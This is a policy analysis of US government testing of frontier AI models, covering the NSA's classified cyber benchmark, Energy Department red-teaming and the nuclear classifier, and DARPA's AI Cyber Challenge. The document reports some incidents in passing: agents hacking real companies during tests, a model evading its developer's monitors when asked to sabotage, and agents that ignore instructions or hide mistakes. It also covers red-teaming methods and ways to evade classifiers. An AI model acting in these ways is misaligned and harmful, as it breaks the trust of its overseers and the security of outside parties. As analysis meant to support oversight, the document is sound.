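President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns the defence of computer networks. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House announced in July as GOLD EAGLE. Section 3 covers testing and gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to act. The Defense Department acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

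Section 3(a) of the order calls for a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (the White House's cybersecurity chief), the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. NIST's director has a say in the overall design but isn't on that list. Read strictly, the wording lets the NSA's director set the threshold but doesn't specify who decides whether a model has crossed it. The Next Web (2026) interprets the order as having the director decide which models count. This reading is more likely because the order gives that job to nobody else. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

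Section 3(b) of the order describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. They get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, not from the public release as press reports often say, so the public could get the model much more than a month after the government does.

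An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing, and his adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying releases. A month is probably enough to measure hacking ability, since the British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, but it would be very little time for an uplift study.

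Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Just Security argues that the order could not have created such a power, because it invokes no statute that would support one. Under Section 5, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a developer cannot use it to challenge the label. The agencies also have to build all this from existing budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

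### The unpublished framework

The government began controlling releases before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive on its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI said such a process should not "become the long-term default". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June.

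Officials finished the framework at the end of July. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported this on 3 August, but the White House official did not say what the tests measure or how the government will report the results. The White House met selected companies the next day. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

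People briefed on White House meetings are the source of what outsiders know about the framework's contents. Protect Democracy collected their accounts from Axios. They describe a covered model as a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, and say the framework clearly defines neither part of this description. The framework does not cover open models. Officials from several agencies would carry out the 30-day review, during which the model would sit in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees would have restricted access.

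Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Treasury. It did not sue the NSA, so the case is unlikely to produce the agency's own records of the benchmark.

The science office responded first, with 132 pages. Marcus (2026) posted samples in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, and they are almost entirely redacted. They show little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

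On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a letter refusing to release any of the 30 records, 60 pages in all, that the government had found. It came with an index of what the government was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The index is more informative than the 132 pages:

- The framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
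- Another 28 records, nearly all emails, tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before release. The first is from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they had a finished framework.
- The remaining record is a draft of an executive order from 24 May, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government cites it as its record on legal authority. It may discuss a statute, but the search apparently turned up no separate document that names one.

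One of the government's reasons for withholding the framework is hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. The letter relies partly on the exemption for national security secrets, which covers only properly classified information. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process, and in August a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either somebody classified the framework later or the official was mistaken. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the question.

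### GPT-6 Astra's path to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best model to follow through the process because the company discussed it publicly for a month before release. In late July, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman visited the White House to discuss the new tests and the company's upcoming models. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, and slowed the model's development. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

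By 1 September, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), meaning that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to get that rating. Altman then confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the review voluntary and "productive" and added, "But we of course did it."

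OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes the company's own findings on hacking, jailbreaks and monitoring but does not mention the NSA, a government score or a "covered" label.

The public record doesn't show when the government got access to Astra, how long it had access, which agency ran the tests, whether the testers had a version without safeguards, what Astra scored, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Twenty-seven days passed between the news of the slowdown and the release, which would fit a 30-day review, but the review could also have taken only a few days. The NSA has not said that Astra is a covered model. It very probably is, because a threshold that excluded a model able to break into well-protected systems on its own would cover almost nothing. The emails about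 trusted partners don't settle the matter, because the index does not identify the model or models.

### Why an intelligence agency might be a good tester

The NSA is qualified mainly because its staff attack and defend real networks. Public tests of hacking ability are mostly artificial. The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked, for example, was undefended. People who break into defended systems for a living can build a harder, more realistic test and judge whether a model's proposed attack would work on a real network.

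The agency also has a good deal of secret information about the tools foreign hackers already have, so it can assess whether a model would add anything to them. That is a better basis for a threshold than a round number on a public benchmark. The agency can also write test questions from unpublished security flaws, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold.

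The agency also has secure facilities, and events in the summer of 2026 made the need for them fairly clear. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A classified, isolated network is a safer place to test a model's hacking ability. But some danger remains. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about unreleased models in federal systems gives spies a new target.

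The NSA wants a large role. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### Objections and replies

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that developers cannot see or contest the test the NSA uses to apply its label. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense, he wrote that they can decline the program but not the label. The same agency writes the test, sets the pass mark and interprets the result. The GLM-5.2 evaluation showed that test conditions can change scores a lot, so the agency could move a borderline model above or below the pass mark by changing the prompt or the computing budget, and nobody outside would notice. The director has to consult other officials but does not need their agreement.

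A defender of the order can reply that the label has no legal consequences, because a covered model's developer may still refuse access and release the model. The Next Web makes a similar point about Astra, saying that the government did not withhold approval because it had none to give. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, since every developer saw what happened to Anthropic in June. It warns that a president could use the same leverage to hold back a favoured company's rival.

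The Next Web is right about the law, and the Center is probably right about the incentives. But the pressure comes from export controls, which the Commerce Department used without relying on Section 3. Removing the NSA from the process would leave the department with that power. Publishing the criteria would help more, because a company could show that officials had treated it differently from a competitor.

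Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Few critics want the government to stop testing. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes for the group suing the government that these models should get rigorous safety and security tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the hacking benchmarks classified and adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, to tell developers whether a review applies to them. Outsiders with security clearances could also repeat the tests, as in a proposal to bring in FFRDCs as assessors. Neither change would reveal an exploit, so protecting the test questions does not justify hiding the seven pages of rules. The secrecy may also affect allies. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers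 from sharing models with foreign governments, which could include Britain's testers.

The NSA is also a likely user of the models it tests. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to work with industry to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models. An agency with early access to a powerful hacking model could use it to find flaws to exploit in its own spying. The executive order makes the government's access subject to "use" requirements as well as confidentiality, but it is unclear whether those requirements forbid spying operations during the review, because the relevant text is unpublished.

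Finally, the benchmark covers only hacking. It would not detect a model that helps someone make a pathogen, and it measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra respects security boundaries better than its predecessor but is also better at controlling its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. A test of hacking skill would miss all of this. The usual defence is that the danger of hacking prompted the order and that the NSA should stick to what it knows. That is reasonable for the NSA, but a model can then pass the government's most secretive review without anyone there checking whether it could help with biological or nuclear weapons.

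## The Energy Department's national laboratories: weapons risks, secure testbeds and computing

The Department of Energy is responsible for America's nuclear weapons, so it is the natural body to check whether an AI model could help someone build one. Its weapons and nonproliferation arm, the NNSA, leads the federal government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to *AI*, a web page about the department's national security work. On chemical and biological threats, the department has the smaller role of coordinating assessments across agencies.

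### What the laboratories have

Three of the 17 national laboratories specialise in nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. They employ people who can tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct and who may lawfully see Restricted Data, the nuclear secrets that most outside testers can't access.

AI developers have to manage without this. To test its o1 model, OpenAI recruited nine experts on radiological and nuclear subjects to question a version it had not trained to refuse, and it limited the exercise to unclassified information. Such a test can show how well a model knows the open literature, but not whether it has deduced classified information.

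In October 2024 President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gave the NNSA 120 days to seek a way of testing models for these risks quickly and systematically. The plan included classified and unclassified tests, some using Restricted Data, along with automated evaluations that the NNSA would keep up to date and an interface for human red-teamers.

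*Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes dedicated AI testbeds at seven of the laboratories, which would also be suitable for such tests. The testbeds range from single processors to systems with hundreds of linked computers. The department keeps separate systems for open science, for sensitive but unclassified information and for classified data, so a test could begin on an open system and move to a classified one if the answers came too close to revealing secret information. Other agencies can use some of this equipment, and the department works with them on red-teaming.

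The laboratories also have supercomputers. Livermore's El Capitan can perform 2.79 quintillion calculations per second, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's budget testimony to Congress. Most evaluations need far less computing power, since putting a few hundred questions to a model takes a modest number of servers. A large machine is more useful for running a closed model inside a secure network.

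In August 2025, Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processors, began running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network, according to *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2025). The laboratory uses the models for weapons and other security research rather than testing, but the arrangement shows that a developer will let a government laboratory run a model that the public can reach only through the company's own servers. Whether testers could also examine the model's internals would depend on the agreement with the developer.

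### Red-teaming Claude on a secret network

NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried to get the models to give information that could help someone make a nuclear weapon. The pilot was due to end in February 2025. Anthropic believed it was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The company used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use.

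Because Anthropic did not disclose the findings, outsiders can't tell whether either model gave the testers anything useful. Both models were on sale to the public during the pilot, so it was not a pre-deployment test. If the NNSA had found something alarming, Anthropic could have changed the model or its filters, but only after months of public use.

The NNSA has a good reason not to comment on its test results. If it announced every clean result, people could infer from its silence about a later model that testers had found a problem. A rule of never commenting prevents this, but it also means the public cannot judge the testing.

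### How they built the nuclear classifier

After about a year of red-teaming, the two sides began developing a safeguard. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations with Claude into worrying and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. The classifier flags people who seem to be trying to get information about nuclear weapons from Claude, but does not measure how much Claude knows about them.

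NNSA staff used what they had learned from red-teaming to list signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about developing weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier that works in real time.

Checking the classifier was harder because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they used synthetic data. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

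This arrangement is probably the most reusable part of the project. It let the NNSA and Anthropic build a classifier without the NNSA sharing its secrets or Anthropic showing the government customers' chats. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

### What "96% accuracy" measures

Anthropic reported that in the synthetic test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Press reports mostly repeated the last figure, which is the least informative because it depends on how many prompts of each kind Anthropic put in the test.

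The mix follows from the three numbers. If p is the share of prompts that were worrying, then

0.948 × p + 1.00 × (1 − p) = 0.962

which gives a p of about 0.73. So nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying. In a set of 300, that would be roughly 220 worrying prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and 80 harmless ones. The same classifier would have scored 97.4% on an even mix and 99.5% if only one prompt in ten had been worrying. On real traffic, where worrying conversations are very rare, a program that labelled everything harmless would be more than 99.9% accurate and completely useless.

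The miss rate of about 5% is more useful. It means that someone who asks one clearly dangerous question will probably trigger the classifier, and someone who asks several will almost certainly trigger it, unless the misses have something in common. They may well, and a person who learned which phrasings got through could use them every time. An average over synthetic prompts doesn't measure how well the classifier works against someone looking for such phrasings.

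The lack of false alarms is also only weak evidence of a low error rate, because the test included only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have about a 9% chance of passing that test without a mistake. Even a small error rate matters a lot when worrying conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are worrying, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would catch about 95 of the worrying conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes. That could be manageable if a person or an automated system reviews the flags before Anthropic acts on them.

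The results also warrant caution because Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). If the final figures came from prompts already used to develop the classifier, they overstate how well it would do on new ones. Anthropic called the testing preliminary.

### Performance on real conversations

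Anthropic used the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic and said that it performed well, but gave no error rates. It did report that the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about current affairs when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly identified these as harmless.

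Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier catches real threats is an accidental blind test, in which the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts sent to Claude by company red-teamers who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than a planned demonstration. But professional red-teamers write prompts that resemble the synthetic ones, and neither Anthropic nor the NNSA can count the real attempts that the classifier missed.

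Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater". She is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, according to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, she argues, there are none for the classifier to protect.

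Khlaaf is right that a classifier is no evidence that Claude was dangerous in the first place. But a model can combine scattered public facts and calculate from them, while Khlaaf's argument relies on the assumption that it can only repeat what it has read. The Atomic Energy Act treats the result of such work as secret even if every fact behind it was public. A company also has some reason to notice a customer who keeps asking for help with a bomb, even if the help is worthless. The dispute depends on how much Claude could add to the open literature. The NNSA spent a year measuring this but has not published the results.

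### Is knowledge the obstacle?

*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports on workshops that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The experts said the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is getting high-quality nuclear material rather than knowledge, which is another reason to doubt that nuclear knowledge is the right thing to test. They considered theft of material and sabotage of a nuclear site the worst outcomes. AI might help with either by piecing together public information about a site, planning an attack or deceiving staff.

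The Frontier Model Forum concludes that stress-testing the security of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing AI models. This conclusion is convenient for the Forum's members, since it moves the work from AI companies to the people who guard nuclear material. The workshops left out weapons development because discussing it properly requires classified information. They are therefore a good guide to theft and sabotage, but not to how much a model could help a government that already has the material.

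Still, the physical point is sound, and it affects what the laboratories should work on. NNSA red-teaming matters most for the risk that AI makes a state's weapons programme faster or cheaper. For terrorists without nuclear material, it is probably more informative to test whether an AI agent can break into or disrupt industrial control systems, and Livermore has built a testbed for something similar.

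### A biology experiment at Los Alamos

Biology is different because the raw materials are common and practical skill is the main barrier. Los Alamos and OpenAI therefore tried to find out whether a chatbot can teach that skill to people who have never worked in a laboratory. This kind of uplift study is rare, because most earlier studies of biological uplift tested planning or knowledge on paper.

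The original plan, which OpenAI announced in 2024, was to use GPT-4o's vision and voice so that a volunteer could show the model a bench and talk to it. In early trials, volunteers found the voice and camera distracting and used text instead. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none, which the researchers called the "red-button" problem. They switched to o1, a text-based reasoning model, and the problem seemed to go away.

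*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) covers the final study, which involved ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. All ten were given the same harmless task of making a common laboratory bacterium produce a precursor of insulin. The task took three days, each with its own pass mark, and a chemical analysis at the end checked for the protein. Participants had two attempts, and an expert helped those who got stuck.

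| Result | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The large difference in the first row is weak evidence of an effect because there were only ten participants. If o1 made no difference and four of the ten were going to finish anyway, a random split would put at least three of those four in the o1 group about 26% of the time. By the final row, the groups differ by one person. The expert help also makes the comparison harder to interpret, since a participant who succeeds on the second attempt after talking to a biologist has had uplift from the biologist.

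The day-by-day results are more useful. Nearly everyone in both groups passed the first day, and everyone who reached the third day passed it. On the second day, participants had to grow the altered bacteria and switch on production of the protein. Three of the four remaining internet users and two of the five o1 users failed this step on their first attempt. If a model helps novices, it would help at a step like this, and a larger study could concentrate on it. The o1 users complained that the model's answers were too long and slowed them down.

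Romero-Severson and colleagues call the work a pilot, say it was too small for statistical significance and describe the results only as "consistent with" uplift. The laboratory's publicity was less careful. Five months before the paper appeared, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said that the findings "show" ways AI can raise novices' skills, and did not mention the comparison group.

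The researchers also argue that people vary too much for uplift studies to aim for statistical significance, and that the studies should instead record in detail how participants use the model. This is a good way to find out how a model helps, but it is less useful to an official who has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because ten detailed accounts aren't enough to establish whether the model helps.

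They also concede that a study like this takes weeks to months and can't be repeated for every new release. They suggest running one or more large experiments, perhaps through a consortium, to find the steps at which AI makes a difference, then turning those steps into automated tests for later models. This seems like the right division of labour, although the tests would need regular replacement. For example, the red-button fault would have been a good test question for GPT-4o but useless for o1, a change that took place within a single project.

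Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research budget, its human-subjects board approved the design, and its staff carried out the study and wrote it up. OpenAI provided the models and technical help. The study was fairly independent by the standards of industry collaborations, though it still depended on OpenAI's willingness to take part. The laboratories have published much less about frontier models and chemical weapons.

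### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

Livermore has built two testbeds with the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, CESER, for people who run or supply the electricity system. Neither involves nuclear secrets.

The first testbed is Mjölnir, which the department launched in April 2026. A user, such as a power company, uploads an AI model that helps to plan or run the grid, then picks attacks from the platform and watches how they affect the model. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the results show how likely the model is to behave wrongly or unsafely or to reveal private data, and how it performs when something fails.

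If a utility uses a model to forecast electricity demand, an attacker who altered a few of the model's input readings might skew the forecast enough to cause a shortage. The utility could use Mjölnir to measure how much a given amount of tampering moves the forecast, then run the same attack on a rival product and buy the more robust one. Most models of this kind are small and specialised, so Mjölnir is of little use for testing a frontier model.

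Stormbreaker, which followed in July, is a closer fit because it extends Mjölnir to large language models and AI agents working in power systems and operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the reasonable criticism that ordinary benchmarks change only the model, when an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the tools it has and the system it is working on.

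Stormbreaker has two methods for dealing with this. In "configuration transfer", the tester changes one or more of these things in a controlled way and measures the effect. In "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario harder and harder until the model fails.

Suppose a tester uses both methods to find out whether an agent could interfere with a simulated substation. The tester first uses configuration transfer, running the same scenario with and without a network-scanning tool. If the agent succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts without the tool and 14 of 20 with it, the danger lies largely in the combination of agent and tool, and restricting the tool may do more good than restricting the model. The tester then uses limit discovery, adding defences one at a time, such as a separate control network or an alarm that cuts off the session, and recording which one stops the agent.

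Both methods address problems that came up in NIST's tests, such as the effect of a single prompt on GLM-5.2's mathematics scores and the lack of defenders in the network that Kimi K3 attacked. Limit discovery also avoids saturation, as long as the tester can keep making the scenario harder until the AI system fails.

The department released both testbeds without any scores for named frontier models. Stormbreaker's design is promising, but its value to the public will depend on who uses it, because a utility or an AI company that tests its own product on Livermore's machines can withhold a bad result.

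### Oak Ridge and testing at scale

The Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee studies how attackers can fool or manipulate AI systems or extract information from them. It works on image recognition, biometric systems, satellite pictures and drones as well as language models. The laboratory says on its web page *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that the centre looks at the whole system around a model, including hardware, data suppliers and the people who operate it.

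The centre's two main tools are Lantern, which lets a researcher try attacks on a model interactively, and Photon, which runs huge numbers of probes at once on Frontier, Oak Ridge's supercomputer. Edmon Begoli, the centre's director, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that the tools would shorten security evaluations and give some insight into how models make decisions. The centre also tests AI-based cyber defences on a practice network that simulates malware and large volumes of activity.

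Photon is interesting because some failures are too rare for a normal test to find. Suppose one in every 10,000 variations of a prompt gets past a model's safeguards. A tester has about a 3% chance of finding one that works after trying 300 variations, and about a 95% chance after trying 30,000. If the model has hundreds of millions of users, one of them will eventually enter such a prompt, so the larger test is closer to real conditions.

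But this only works if the model runs on Oak Ridge's own computers. Open-weight models can run there, and so can closed ones if the developer installs them, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos. If testers have to send every query to a company's servers, the company controls the speed and can see the questions, and the supercomputer is idle most of the time. Oak Ridge calls CAISER the country's leading centre in its field, but so far CAISER is better known for its tools than for published findings about frontier models.

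### The laboratories as customers

The main objection to using the laboratories as testers is that they buy, use and promote the products they would be testing. This has gone a long way:

- About 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories were to get access to OpenAI's models under a partnership reported by The Decoder.
- Livermore offered Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000, for work that includes research on nuclear deterrence, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*.
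- Congress gave the department $150 million, available through 2026, to develop what the law calls "transformational artificial intelligence models" with industry.
- The Genesis Mission, President Trump's programme for speeding up science with AI, had $293 million in competitive funding for 26 scientific and technical challenges by April 2026.
- In December 2026 the department's undersecretary for science, Darío Gil, said that it was already deploying AI agents across the laboratories and working towards a broader network, as Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, reported.

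The department's own publicity mixes its roles as a tester and a user of AI. On the web page where it claims the lead in nuclear safety testing, the department also says that AI could "drastically reduce the time to field a new weapon system". Anthropic mixed the roles too in an announcement about the Genesis Mission, listing the nuclear classifier and the Claude rollout at Livermore side by side as past projects with the department.

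How much this matters depends on what the laboratory is testing. On nuclear misuse, the NNSA's interests mostly favor careful testing. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is one of its main purposes, and time saved at Livermore would not make up for missing a model that helps someone build a bomb. A laboratory that runs a model on a classified network also has its own reasons to check whether the model leaks information.

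The conflict of interest is more serious for tests of reliability and conduct. A laboratory might find that an agent sometimes ignores instructions or hides its mistakes, a year after the laboratory's director praised the same company's agents and thousands of staff came to rely on them. Publishing the finding would embarrass the laboratory and might interrupt its work. The laboratory could avoid publishing without falsifying anything, by calling the finding preliminary and putting off the follow-up.

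The Energy Department's testing can also be vulnerable because the department is a customer of the company whose models it tests. Early in 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, after the company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). A dispute about military contracts had thus put the nuclear testing at risk. NIST's centre kept publishing scores for Anthropic's models, but it used commercial cloud services to access them, and those services are unsuitable for tests that involve nuclear secrets.

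### Security risks of working together

The partnerships also give spies more ways to steal secrets. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that weapons systems sit on isolated networks but much of the research around them does not. If AI companies train and run models in those less protected areas, a hacker seeking a company's trade secrets could also obtain information about nuclear work.

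Some partners are also less secure than others. The administration plans an American Science Cloud, which would make laboratory data easier to share among government, companies and universities. Every new member would give hackers another possible way in, so someone who can't get into Livermore might try a university that holds a copy of the data. CSIS points to Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take sensitive data from other targets.

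The third concern is that American officials who discovered an intruder near nuclear systems might mistake commercial spying for preparation to attack, and respond much more forcefully than they otherwise would. This is plausible but speculative, and the risk of escalation could also make foreign governments more careful. CSIS recommends requiring strict identity checks for the Science Cloud, keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories, treating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure and renewing the law that protects companies that share information about threats.

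Most of these concerns are about joint research. Testing one model on an isolated network for a few weeks creates far fewer connections than a shared science cloud does, though an unreleased model would be as tempting a target at a lab as at the NSA.

### Can the testers be separate?

One reply to both objections is that the department can separate safety testing from its science programmes. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), a trade publication, calls the NNSA a "semi-autonomous agency" within the department. The Genesis Mission belongs largely to the science side, under Gil. On this view, NNSA specialists can test models on their own classified systems while other laboratories use the models.

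That works reasonably well for security. Classified testing doesn't need the Science Cloud, and the NNSA could keep its test questions and results off any network that outside partners can reach.

Separating the NNSA from the science programmes works less well for conflicts of interest, because the NNSA's weapons laboratories would be both testers and customers of AI companies. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which all belong to the NNSA, share the Venado supercomputer, which has OpenAI's models on it. When Venado went into classified service, the NNSA's acting head, Teresa Robbins, said that the partnership with OpenAI would help all three with their "most pressing national security problems".

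Separating AI testing from weapons work within the NNSA would be more useful. Wendin Smith, the official who spoke for the Claude red-teaming in 2024, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, not for designing or maintaining weapons. Staff in that part of the agency have little to gain from a model that speeds up weapons research, though they answer to the same administrator as the staff who would benefit. They could fix their test plan in advance, as NIST's centre did for DeepSeek V4, and send the results simultaneously to their superiors and to cleared officials at another agency, perhaps through TRAINS, the interagency task force based at NIST's centre. The administrator could still overrule a finding, but could not suppress it without the other agency knowing.

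The department would need an arrangement like this before Congress gave it a larger role, as the proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act would. A developer that dislikes the NNSA's questions can now decline to take part. If testing became compulsory, companies would have much more reason to lobby the department, and they would probably start with the laboratories that depend on their models.

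## DARPA: prize challenges and research on new test methods

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, pays outside teams to attempt research that may well fail. An official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) said the agency's mission is to "prevent and create strategic surprise". DARPA runs no laboratories like Livermore and has no permanent staff who test AI models.

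DARPA's programme managers are usually scientists, engineers or military officers who join the agency for a few years. Each programme has a budget and an end date, and a separate contractor often measures the research teams' results. When a programme ends, another organisation has to take over anything useful it produced.

DARPA managers often leave before their programmes end. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, the call for one of the programmes below, named Hava Siegelmann as manager. By 2021 Bruce Draper, a professor at Colorado State University, was in charge. The AI Cyber Challenge also changed managers midway. New managers bring fresh ideas, but few stay long enough to test several generations of models in the same way.

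### The AI Cyber Challenge as a test

The AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) was a contest to build programs that could, without human help, find and fix security flaws in open-source software that hospitals and other critical services depend on. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. An earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, used simplified programs on an artificial operating system. DARPA (2016) called it the world's first all-machine hacking tournament.

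Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so a tester can't calculate what share of them a system has missed. The organisers therefore planted their own. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, which had 63 planted flaws and 48 scored challenges built on 24 open-source projects. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old flaws rather than reusing those, because a language model might have memorised the originals. In 16 challenges a flaw could be anywhere in the project, while in the other 32 the system had to examine a recent change to the code. Eight challenges had no planted flaw and tested whether the systems would find real ones.

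The points reflected how much work a submission would save a software developer:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that fixes the flaw and leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on whether an automated security alert is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A "bundle" linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

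The first three lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. A proof and patch submitted immediately were worth 8 points together, but only 4 at the last minute. A wrong bundle reduced the score because it would mislead a developer.

The organisers also reduced a system's points on each challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. A system with 10% wrong lost almost nothing, one with 50% wrong lost 6%, and one with 60% wrong lost 13%. These figures fit a penalty equal to the error rate raised to the fourth power (0.5⁴ is about 0.06). Without the penalty, the security company Theori would have come second instead of third and won $1.5 million more in prize money.

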